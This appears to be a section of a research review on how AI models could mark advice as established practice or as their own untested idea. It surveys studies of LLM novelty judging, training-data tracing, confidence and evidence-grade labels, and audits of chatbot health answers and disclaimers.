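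None of the models gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it. They mostly gave 3s and 4s. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights the five scores equally, but choosing scores at random would get about 18.5. GPT-5's scores were off by an average of 0.93 points, whereas giving every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5 raised about 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work already contained. An assistant might therefore do better to list the familiar parts of a plan and its own additions than to give a one-word verdict. But it would first need to find the earlier work, which the researchers supplied in this test.

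*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to give ratings in the middle of the scale. In the paper's remedy, the model first reasons about an idea without giving a score. A probe then reads a novelty category from the model's activations at the end of that reasoning, and the software inserts the category into the text before the model writes its final answer.

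Across nine open-weight models, this method beat the best alternative by a relative average of 22.3%, but its scores were only between 20.0 and 25.2 out of 100, not far above random choice. Three of the models still never identified an idea that wasn't novel. Tayebi Arasteh's findings are a reason to check whether a word counter does as well on the same ideas. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

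Models do better when the cases are clear and the question is only whether an idea is novel. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used conference papers that most reviewers had praised for originality and none had faulted for lacking it, and papers that most had faulted and none had praised. They also added ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they assumed were less novel than the praised papers. An expert who checked 30 pairs agreed every time. The best of six judges, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.5 out of 100 on the human ideas and 88.9 when the less novel ideas came from Sonnet 4.5.

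These verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. In one version of the test, a judge had to choose the novel idea from a pair, and the prompt mentioned that reviewers had found one novel and the other not. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted that detail, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a model-written idea, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points. The same edit affected other judges much less. A developer who tested a novelty label with one model and one prompt would learn little about how the label performs with a different model or prompt.

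Giving the judges related papers helped some of them and hurt others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after it was given papers that each described one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". An assistant could make the same mistake with the nurse's timetable if a search returned papers on its separate parts.

Model judges may also be too generous to other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) describes RQ-Bench, which compares research questions that computer scientists had pursued with questions that models wrote from the same background papers. Two experts and two models compared 50 pairs blind and chose the less obvious question in each.

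| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs, so many had no clear right answer. Still, both experts leaned towards the human questions, while both models leaned the other way. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed close to the background papers. A second model may therefore be a poor check on whether an assistant's suggestion is new, since it may respond to the same surface features.

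Even a perfect judge of research ideas could give the nurse the wrong label. Reviewers ask whether an idea is original enough to publish, and Sternlicht and colleagues told their judges not to give credit for trivial innovation. The timetable would probably not meet that standard, because it arranges well-known methods in a fairly obvious way. But nobody has tested it, and she needs to know that. A status label should depend on whether anyone has tried the plan, even if the plan is unoriginal.

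### Inventions presented as standard, and known methods presented as new

If the assistant presents its timetable as standard treatment, the nurse is likely to trust it for too long, and she won't think a bad result is unusual enough to report.

Presenting a known method as new causes different harm. If the assistant tells a user with insomnia that limiting her time in bed is its own idea, she may skip the best-supported treatment available or give it up after one bad week. She also won't look for existing advice about who should avoid it. The method may even be one that researchers have already tested and rejected. For example, thigh-length compression stockings failed in a large trial of stroke patients, and a patient wouldn't learn this from someone who suggested them as a new idea.

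No one seems to have counted how often assistants make either mistake in personal advice. In mathematics, where people check AI results closely, known work often looks new at first. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes researchers who were excited by GPT-5's proof of a result they had wondered about for years, then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's output had not mentioned Alon, but his paper came up when the researchers put the question to GPT-5 Pro in a fresh query.

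This suggests that asking in a new conversation is an easy way to check whether a plan already exists. The assistant may find a source that it didn't mention while composing the plan. But this is a single case, and the researchers used a stronger version of the model for the second query.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied Google's Gemini to 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the project settled the status of 13, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Feng and colleagues warn that AI may commit "subconscious plagiarism".

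*From Solvers to Research* also counts entries in a public wiki on AI and the Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. It lists 57 results that an AI produced largely alone and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 24, people found such work only afterwards. So about 30% of the 81 results that could at first have passed as new had a precedent.

A proof is equally correct whether it is old or new, so mislabeling it as one or the other mainly affects who gets the credit. Labeling advice as new or established also affects how much the user should rely on it.

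### Searching the training data

Software could check whether an assistant's advice already appears in the text the model learned from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. That data contains 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens (pieces of words).

The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the data. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, and shows the user up to ten documents that contain each one. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

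OLMoTrace can show that an apparently original phrase is a copy. In one example, it traced "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But it matches exact wording, so it can't reliably show whether the advice itself is new. If a sleep manual described the four-hour block in different words, the tool would miss it. It might also match every instruction in the twelve-day timetable to some web page, even if no page contained the whole plan.

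Rewording easily defeats this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up the matching text, and the true source no longer ranked first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document is not evidence for the answer and may not have caused it. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so users of the leading assistants can't search it for matches.

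### An empty search

A search of guidelines and research papers is more useful, because it can look for the same idea in different words and often shows who tested it. It can establish that a plan already exists, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the plan is new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one AI solution turned out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A search of only research journals could easily have missed that question.

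*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) shows how to report an unsuccessful search honestly. After an AI system solved the problem, a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found nothing. The write-up says that nobody had found prior literature as of the date of writing, but that some may still exist.

An empty search is stronger evidence that a recommendation is new when more of the assistant's recommendations are new to begin with. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are new and 900 appear in existing guidance. It searches for each one, and the search misses existing guidance 20% of the time. It will find nothing for the 100 new recommendations and 180 of the others, so only 100 of the 280 empty searches, or about 36%, are for new advice.

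If a search finds no existing guidance for a recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is new is *b*/(*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*), where *b* is the share of recommendations that are new and *m* is the rate at which the search misses guidance that exists.

| Share of recommendations that are new | Search misses 20% | Search misses 5% | Search misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
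| 30% | 68% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

A second search helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent searches that each miss 20% would together miss only 4%, which raises the 36% to about 74%. If both use the same wrong terms, the second adds nothing. An assistant should therefore vary the wording and search different kinds of sources, such as both guidelines and trial registers.

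The calculation assumes that a search never finds guidance for a plan that is really new. But the assistant could make the same mistake as the judge that took separate ingredients for a finished combination. If it did so with 30 of the 100 new recommendations, it would present those 30 as established. They would be only 4% of the 750 recommendations with a search result, so a spot check could easily miss them.

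The assistant's searches found nothing for 280 recommendations, of which 180 were standard and 100 were new. Calling them all new would produce 180 errors, compared with 100 for calling them all standard. Calling them new is still better if presenting a new idea as standard does more than 1.8 times as much harm as presenting standard advice as new. This is very likely for a plan that could make someone drowsy while driving, but less clear for a harmless relaxation exercise.

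The assistant doesn't have to call the plan either new or established. It could tell the nurse, "I searched sleep guidelines and trial reports today and found no test of this timetable." That is true whenever the search finds nothing, even if the plan isn't new, and a sleep specialist can use it to decide where to look next.

Searches are least informative about everyday relationship advice, because much of what counsellors suggest is probably not in any guideline or paper. If 10% of suggestions were new and a search missed 80% of the customary ones, an empty result would raise the chance that a suggestion is new from 10% to only 12%.

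## Experiments on how people read confidence, sources and grades

Even if an assistant correctly says that nobody has tested its timetable, the nurse may misread the statement, skip it or trust the timetable anyway. Researchers study such reactions by showing randomly assigned groups the same answer with different labels. Most of these experiments vary how confident the assistant appears, and only a few vary the stated quality of the evidence.

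### What "85% confident" means to readers

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-up chats about a drug's side effects with various confidence labels. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they didn't agree on what confidence meant. Their interpretations included:

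- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how closely the answer matches its source
- how far different sources agree
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings within one interview, and the meaning they have in mind affects what they do. One interviewee would use the label to decide "how much research I should put in myself", while another thought high confidence meant the chatbot had done the checking, so she wouldn't need to. Of these meanings, only agreement between sources comes close to evidential status. If the assistant told the nurse it was 85% confident in its timetable, she could easily conclude that somebody had tested it.

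Eight young people are too few to show how common each meaning is. A survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly asked how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident. 79% rated this as important for health advice, 72% for financial decisions and 58% for relationship and family advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. Most looked things up online or read the sources.

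### Labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least thirty seconds looking at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some saw a correct answer and others a badly wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

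Each answer came with one of five indicators or none. Three indicators showed only confidence: a small label reading "high" or "low", a prominent bubble with the same information, and a figure of 85% or 30%. The fourth was a row of source icons. The fifth combined these icons with a sentence, for example that plant experts agreed or that few sources gave the same instructions.

People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and that of incorrect answers at 3.63. Signs of confidence affected these ratings about as little as correctness did, with averages of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low confidence.

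The type of indicator mattered even less. People trusted answers with small confidence labels most, those with source icons second and those with percentages least, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The gap between small labels and percentages was 0.13 in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a small label would have about a 54% chance of trusting the answer more than one who saw a percentage, where 50% would mean no difference.

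The participants then learned whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one (*d* = 1.94). By the same calculation, a person who learned that the answer was right would, about 91% of the time, trust the chatbot more than a person who learned it was wrong.

The labels understandably stopped mattering once people had the answer, because they no longer needed a clue. The nurse, however, will have to wait weeks to see how she sleeps, and even then she won't know whether the timetable or luck was responsible. The ratings people gave before they learned the answer are therefore more relevant to advice, and the labels had only small effects on those.

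Trust also fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer but rose by only 0.45 after a right one, and high-confidence labels made the overall change in trust worse. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be preferable. Such labels would protect the assistant's reputation, but marking every answer as doubtful wouldn't help users.

People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whatever the label. The researchers suggest that confidence labels work less well in medicine, but in their analysis the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics. The experiment may understate what labels can do, because nobody had to act on the answer. Some of the materials were also odd, such as the low-confidence physics answer, which warned of possible disagreement "in the math world" over a basic law of motion.

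### Uncertainty marked word by word

A single label hides which parts of the nurse's answer are established and which are invented, so marking each part separately seems natural. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how finely an assistant should show its uncertainty. The 192 participants were Americans with degrees who did not work in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

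One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for higher model uncertainty.

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% without uncertainty information. There was no sign that this increase was limited to correct answers. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers.

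None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. The diagram may have made people feel that the checking was done. One participant who saw it explained that the AI had already summarised "all key information".

The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word scores came from the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low simply because a synonym would have fitted just as well, while the percentages in the diagram were the model's own estimates. The experiment therefore can't show that fine detail itself caused the changes. It also displayed the model's uncertainty, not the strength of the evidence for each claim. Still, developers who plan to grade every instruction should test whether users stop checking, since a carefully annotated answer can look as if somebody has reviewed it.

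### "I'm not sure, but..." and general warnings

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Kim and colleagues showed people an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. The first-person version may help because it makes clear whose doubt it is.

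*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the work that followed. In a 2025 experiment by another team led by Kim, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less *over-reliance* (following advice that is wrong or needs checking). In the same year, Steyvers and colleagues reported a systematic gap between models' actual knowledge and readers' estimates of it. When they matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

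That result supports honest statements of confidence, but only for questions with a known answer, which the timetable doesn't have.

Blanchard and colleagues are mainly interested in assistants that organisations offer to their customers, patients or staff, such as a hospital's chatbot. Users may assume the organisation has vetted the tool, and its advertising can undo the effect of its disclaimers. Direct studies of these assistants in real settings are rare, so the review draws mostly on 18 studies of AI use in related tasks. Nearly all of them measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people had doubts or tried to check. Reliance alone doesn't show whether someone who followed bad advice missed the warning, ignored it, or checked the advice and failed to find the mistake.

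General warnings had the weakest record. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as readily as those who saw no warning. Specific information looked more promising. In a 2023 study, people found more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail.

A status label is more like the specific information than the general warning, because it is about a particular piece of advice. "I don't know of anyone who has tried this timetable" applies only to the nurse's timetable, while "I can make mistakes" applies equally to the timetable and to her fixed rising time.

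### Friendly tone and the effort of checking

The tone of an answer can make people trust advice that no evidence supports. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant, which actually followed a script containing false claims. One of these claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). The chattier version of the assistant greeted people, made small talk, remembered details and appeared to type its replies letter by letter (the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026).

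People apparently trusted the chatty version more because it weakened their assumption that machines are cold and mechanical. According to Век, it did not make them think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. Some had no way to check, some saw only a cue, some had to click a button to check before they could continue, and the rest could click it if they wanted. The cue alone made little difference. Trust fell only among people who checked. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did.

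The voluntary group's results are hard to interpret because people who chose to check may already have been more suspicious. Requiring people to check largely avoids this problem. But every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking would increase trust in sound advice or make people suspicious of everything.

Yazan (2026) also found that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. People still relied on the chatbot too much even though they could question it further or search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer. The people who most need to learn that a plan is untested may therefore be the least likely to look for that information, which is a reason to put it in the answer itself.

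Making evidence easier to reach can help people check an AI's answers. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a page that showed an AI's verdict on a news claim, with two documents one click away. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. They accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

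Participants in this study were asked to check facts, so they had an obvious reason to read the evidence. A nurse who wants to sleep better may read less of it. Explanations again seemed to replace some of the checking. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

An assistant could similarly show the relevant sentence from the insomnia guideline beside its advice on rising times, but the guideline has no such sentence for the timetable.

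*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice from human nurses more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions often mattered more than its source. Playing a relaxation recording sounds like a sensible cure for tiredness, while spending less time in bed sounds like a strange one. Without a label, the nurse might therefore trust the advice about time in bed least, even though it is the best-tested part of the answer she received.

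### Grades for the quality of evidence

The experiments that come closest to testing status labels change only the stated quality of the evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) used a graphic from *The Lancet* that showed the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 with and without eye protection. In the first of two experiments, 949 Americans saw the same figures with a statement that the quality or certainty of the evidence was either "low", as in the original graphic, or "high".

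| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Evidence "low" | Evidence "high" | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.11 | 4.74 | 0.39 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.16 | 4.64 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of wearing it in busy places | 3.47 | 3.85 | 0.18 |

The effect on trust is modest, though about three times as large as the gap between the two confidence displays in Warren and colleagues' experiment. A person who saw "high" would rate the information as more trustworthy than one who saw "low" about 61% of the time. The effect on what people intended to do was weaker, and the experiment did not measure what they actually did.

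People also thought eye protection worked better when the evidence was labelled "high" quality, even though the infection figures were identical. Some may have confused the quality of the evidence with the size of the effect. But it is reasonable to discount a large benefit if the studies behind it are poor, so their lower rating of eye protection when the evidence was weaker isn't necessarily a mistake.

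These ratings did not differ significantly between graphics that used the word "quality" and those that used "certainty", although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand. Earlier studies had compared letters with symbols and tested summary tables, but Schneider and colleagues note that less research had examined how people react to the grade itself.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, tested whether people understand a grade, which measuring trust doesn't show. They used a real trial of whether wearing glasses reduces COVID-19 infections, ran parallel experiments in the United States and Norway, and analysed answers from 995 people. Each person read a summary that described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's standard wording, described it in plain language, or didn't mention it. The table shows how many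 understood how uncertain the benefit was.

| Description of the uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that people correctly understood whether enough was known to be sure of the effects (odds ratio 2.05, 95% CI 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.34, 95% CI 0.79 to 2.28).

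Each percentage in the table is based on fewer than 100 people, so the exact differences are uncertain. The American experiment also excluded about a quarter of its randomised participants, for reasons such as finishing too quickly or failing attention checks. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on GRADE's wording in advice to the public.

Even when the uncertainty of the benefit was described in plain language, most Americans and nearly half of Norwegians misunderstood it. When the summary included a margin of error, only 21% to 36% of people chose the statement that matched it, depending on the country and version, compared with at most 4% without a margin of error.

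Holst and colleagues also cite trials in which simple explanations about newly approved drugs helped people make decisions that better fitted the evidence. Those explanations are the nearest parallel to telling the nurse that her timetable is new, but a regulator has already examined trials of a newly approved drug, and there are no trials of the timetable.

### Whether labels reduce trust in sound advice

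The data suggest that status labels do not put people off well-supported advice, which eases one objection to using them. Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, with about 1,190 people, included a group that saw no grade. People who saw a grade of "high" did not differ significantly from this group in their trust, their view of how well eye protection worked or their intention to use it. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) stated a more general conclusion in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

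But a "low" grade did reduce trust compared with no grade (*d* = 0.25), and it made eye protection seem less effective (*d* = 0.19). The evidence didn't justify most of the trust that was lost. The loss could still do harm, because a method may work even when the evidence for it is of low certainty, and someone might give up a cheap, safe and useful habit because of the word "low".

A label that makes people equally wary of good and bad advice can easily do more harm than good. Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 unsound, and people follow 80% of each. If a warning on every recommendation cuts both rates to 70%, people follow 2 fewer unsound recommendations but also 8 fewer sound ones. The warning is worthwhile only if following an unsound recommendation does more than four times as much harm as missing a sound one.

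In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of reducing over-reliance on AI with 400 people who were solving logic and estimation problems. They tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that let people work out the answer instead of stating it. Blanchard and colleagues report that each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally didn't become better at deciding when to follow the AI. Similarly, in Warren and colleagues' experiment, low-confidence labels lowered the accuracy ratings of right and wrong answers about equally.

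Those confidence labels were assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct, so they couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant could do better by labeling only its weakly supported advice, if it can identify that advice. It could also separate the grade from the recommendation. It could say, for instance, that researchers have hardly tested wearing sunglasses on the way home as part of a plan like hers, but that sunglasses cost little and are worth trying if she isn't driving in the dark.

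### How people read advice without a label

A second objection is that if an assistant labels some of its advice, people will assume the rest has been checked. Schneider and colleagues' second experiment suggests they may assume this anyway. People who saw no grade responded much like those who saw "high", although the evidence was weak. The experiment could have missed a small difference between these two groups, but people who saw no grade clearly differed from those who saw "low".

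Leaving out the grade therefore also affects how people read advice. If the nurse gets her timetable without a label, she will probably treat it as well supported. Similarly, Holst and colleagues found that only 21% of Americans recognised how uncertain the benefit was when the summary didn't mention it.

The results also suggest that if users will read only a few labels, an assistant should put them on its weakest advice. Telling people that the evidence was poor affected their responses, but telling them it was good had no measurable effect.

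Neither experiment fully tests the objection, because each person saw a single claim, with or without a grade, while an assistant's answer contains several recommendations. Labelling the timetable "untested" might make the unlabelled four-hour block beside it look better established than it would in an answer with no labels. To find out, researchers would have to compare how people rate the block in both answers.

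Information that an AI adds to help people judge a claim can also make their judgement worse. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a preregistered experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, found that the chatbot's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, but the result is a reason to measure whether labels improve people's judgement.

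### Repeated use and invented advice

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and some showed each person only one answer. People who use an assistant every day might learn what its labels mean or stop reading them. A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items with an AI's help. They did 21% better on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their performance on new items without that help had fallen by 15.3%. The study did not test labels, but it shows that an immediate benefit may not last.

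Field trials are also scarce. The experiments on labels and grades used questions about health, plants, physics, logic or the news. Warren and colleagues' survey asked about financial and relationship advice, but their experiment tested neither. People might react differently to "untested" when the advice is about a quarrel with a brother, because they may not expect anyone to have tested such advice.

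None of the experiments described here labelled advice as the assistant's own new idea. Researchers could give shift workers the same timetable in three versions: without a label, with the statement "I put this plan together myself and don't know of anyone who has tested it", and with a letter grade. They should follow the workers for several weeks, because first-day trust ratings can't show whether a label changes how closely people watch their sleep or when they give up on the plan.

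Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If the label affected behaviour as little as Schneider and colleagues' grades affected people's intentions (*d* = 0.18), researchers would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between just two of the versions.

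## Health, financial and relationship advice in real use

In the experiments on labels and grades, researchers prepared the answers that people saw. Researchers can also study deployed assistants by asking them questions, surveying their users and reporting cases in which someone was harmed. These studies mostly measure whether answers are correct, whether they include warnings and whether people check them. They only indirectly address whether the advice is established practice or an untested idea.

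### Answers to health questions

In early 2026, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year.

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They chose fields with a lot of misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats. Meta AI refused two questions, one about anabolic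 steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* (2026) gives average scores by field, with higher scores meaning worse answers: −2.57 for vaccines, −2.12 for cancer, +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. Vaccines and cancer have detailed official guidance that a chatbot can repeat, which may explain part of the difference. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions. That is worrying because requests for advice such as "What should I do?" are open-ended.

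The audit can't show how often today's assistants give bad advice because it included older versions. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5 from 2022 and Grok 2 from 2024 among those tested. The wording of the questions probably also raised the error rate. In a study of ordinary patient-style questions by Draelos and colleagues, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

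Tiller's team came close to measuring evidential status when it checked for false balance, where an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims similar standing. The review *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* (2026) describes a more direct check of ChatGPT's nutrition advice. That assessment found that the advice changed between sessions and that ChatGPT didn't grade the evidence well enough for athletes to judge how much to rely on each recommendation.

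A confident tone is a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compared four chatbots' advice on straightening teeth with an expert consensus. Gemini gave 25 answers out of 40 that raised safety concerns, and at least one rater found overconfident wording in 19 of them. Copilot gave 17 answers that raised safety concerns, and the raters found overconfident wording in none of them. Copilot's main problem was failing to send people for an examination they needed, which softer wording would not have fixed.

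### Sources under the answer

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results, usually with sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. A classifier compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited. After a correction for the classifier's strictness, the cited pages supported about 57% of these statements (95% CI 45% to 69%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

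The researchers also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%. The share of supported statements was also unrelated to these scores. Trusting an overview more because it listed sources would not have helped users pick out the accurate ones.

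Overviews were also more likely to cite no sources on high-risk questions (about 18%) than on low-risk questions (6%), even though sources might matter most when the risk is high. This pattern was weaker for short questions, which are closer to what people usually type into a search engine.

For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. But omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and outright errors for only 11%, so an overview can mislead people without stating anything false. The accuracy criteria rewarded hedging where evidence was uncertain, but the score combines this with medical correctness, so it doesn't show how often the overviews disclosed weak evidence.

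### Disclaimers and hedges

Early chatbots often included a disclaimer that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

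Other studies seem to contradict this decline. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 real patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms. They reported in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) that 97% of the answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in most written answers about back pain but in few answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in most answers about children's hip X-rays, although it tested older models.

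| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Common medical questions | A statement that the model is not qualified to give medical advice | 26.3% (2022 model), 0.97% (2025 models) |
| Reis and colleagues | Undiagnosed symptoms | Any indication that the person should consult a professional | 97% |
| *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation* | Back pain | A health disclaimer | 82.8% (text), 28% (images) |
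| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Hip X-rays | A statement that the model can't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis | 60% to 96.9%, depending on the model |

Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded "consult your doctor", which was what Reis and colleagues were looking for. Reis's team also chose patients who had not yet seen anyone about their symptoms, so advice to see a doctor was often the obvious answer. Models seem to have largely stopped describing their own limits when answering general medical questions, but they still refer people to professionals. This explanation doesn't fit the X-ray results well, because Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o had almost stopped giving disclaimers on images by late 2024.

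A general warning such as "I'm not a doctor" doesn't show which advice is untested, so the loss of these disclaimers makes it less hard to tell established from untested advice than one might conclude from the figures. Such warnings also may not change what people do. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with people's willingness to seek a second opinion.

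Doctors who use AI can correct how certain it sounds. Some American clinics use software that listens to an appointment and drafts notes for the doctor to edit. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the final versions. When clinicians reworded passages, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

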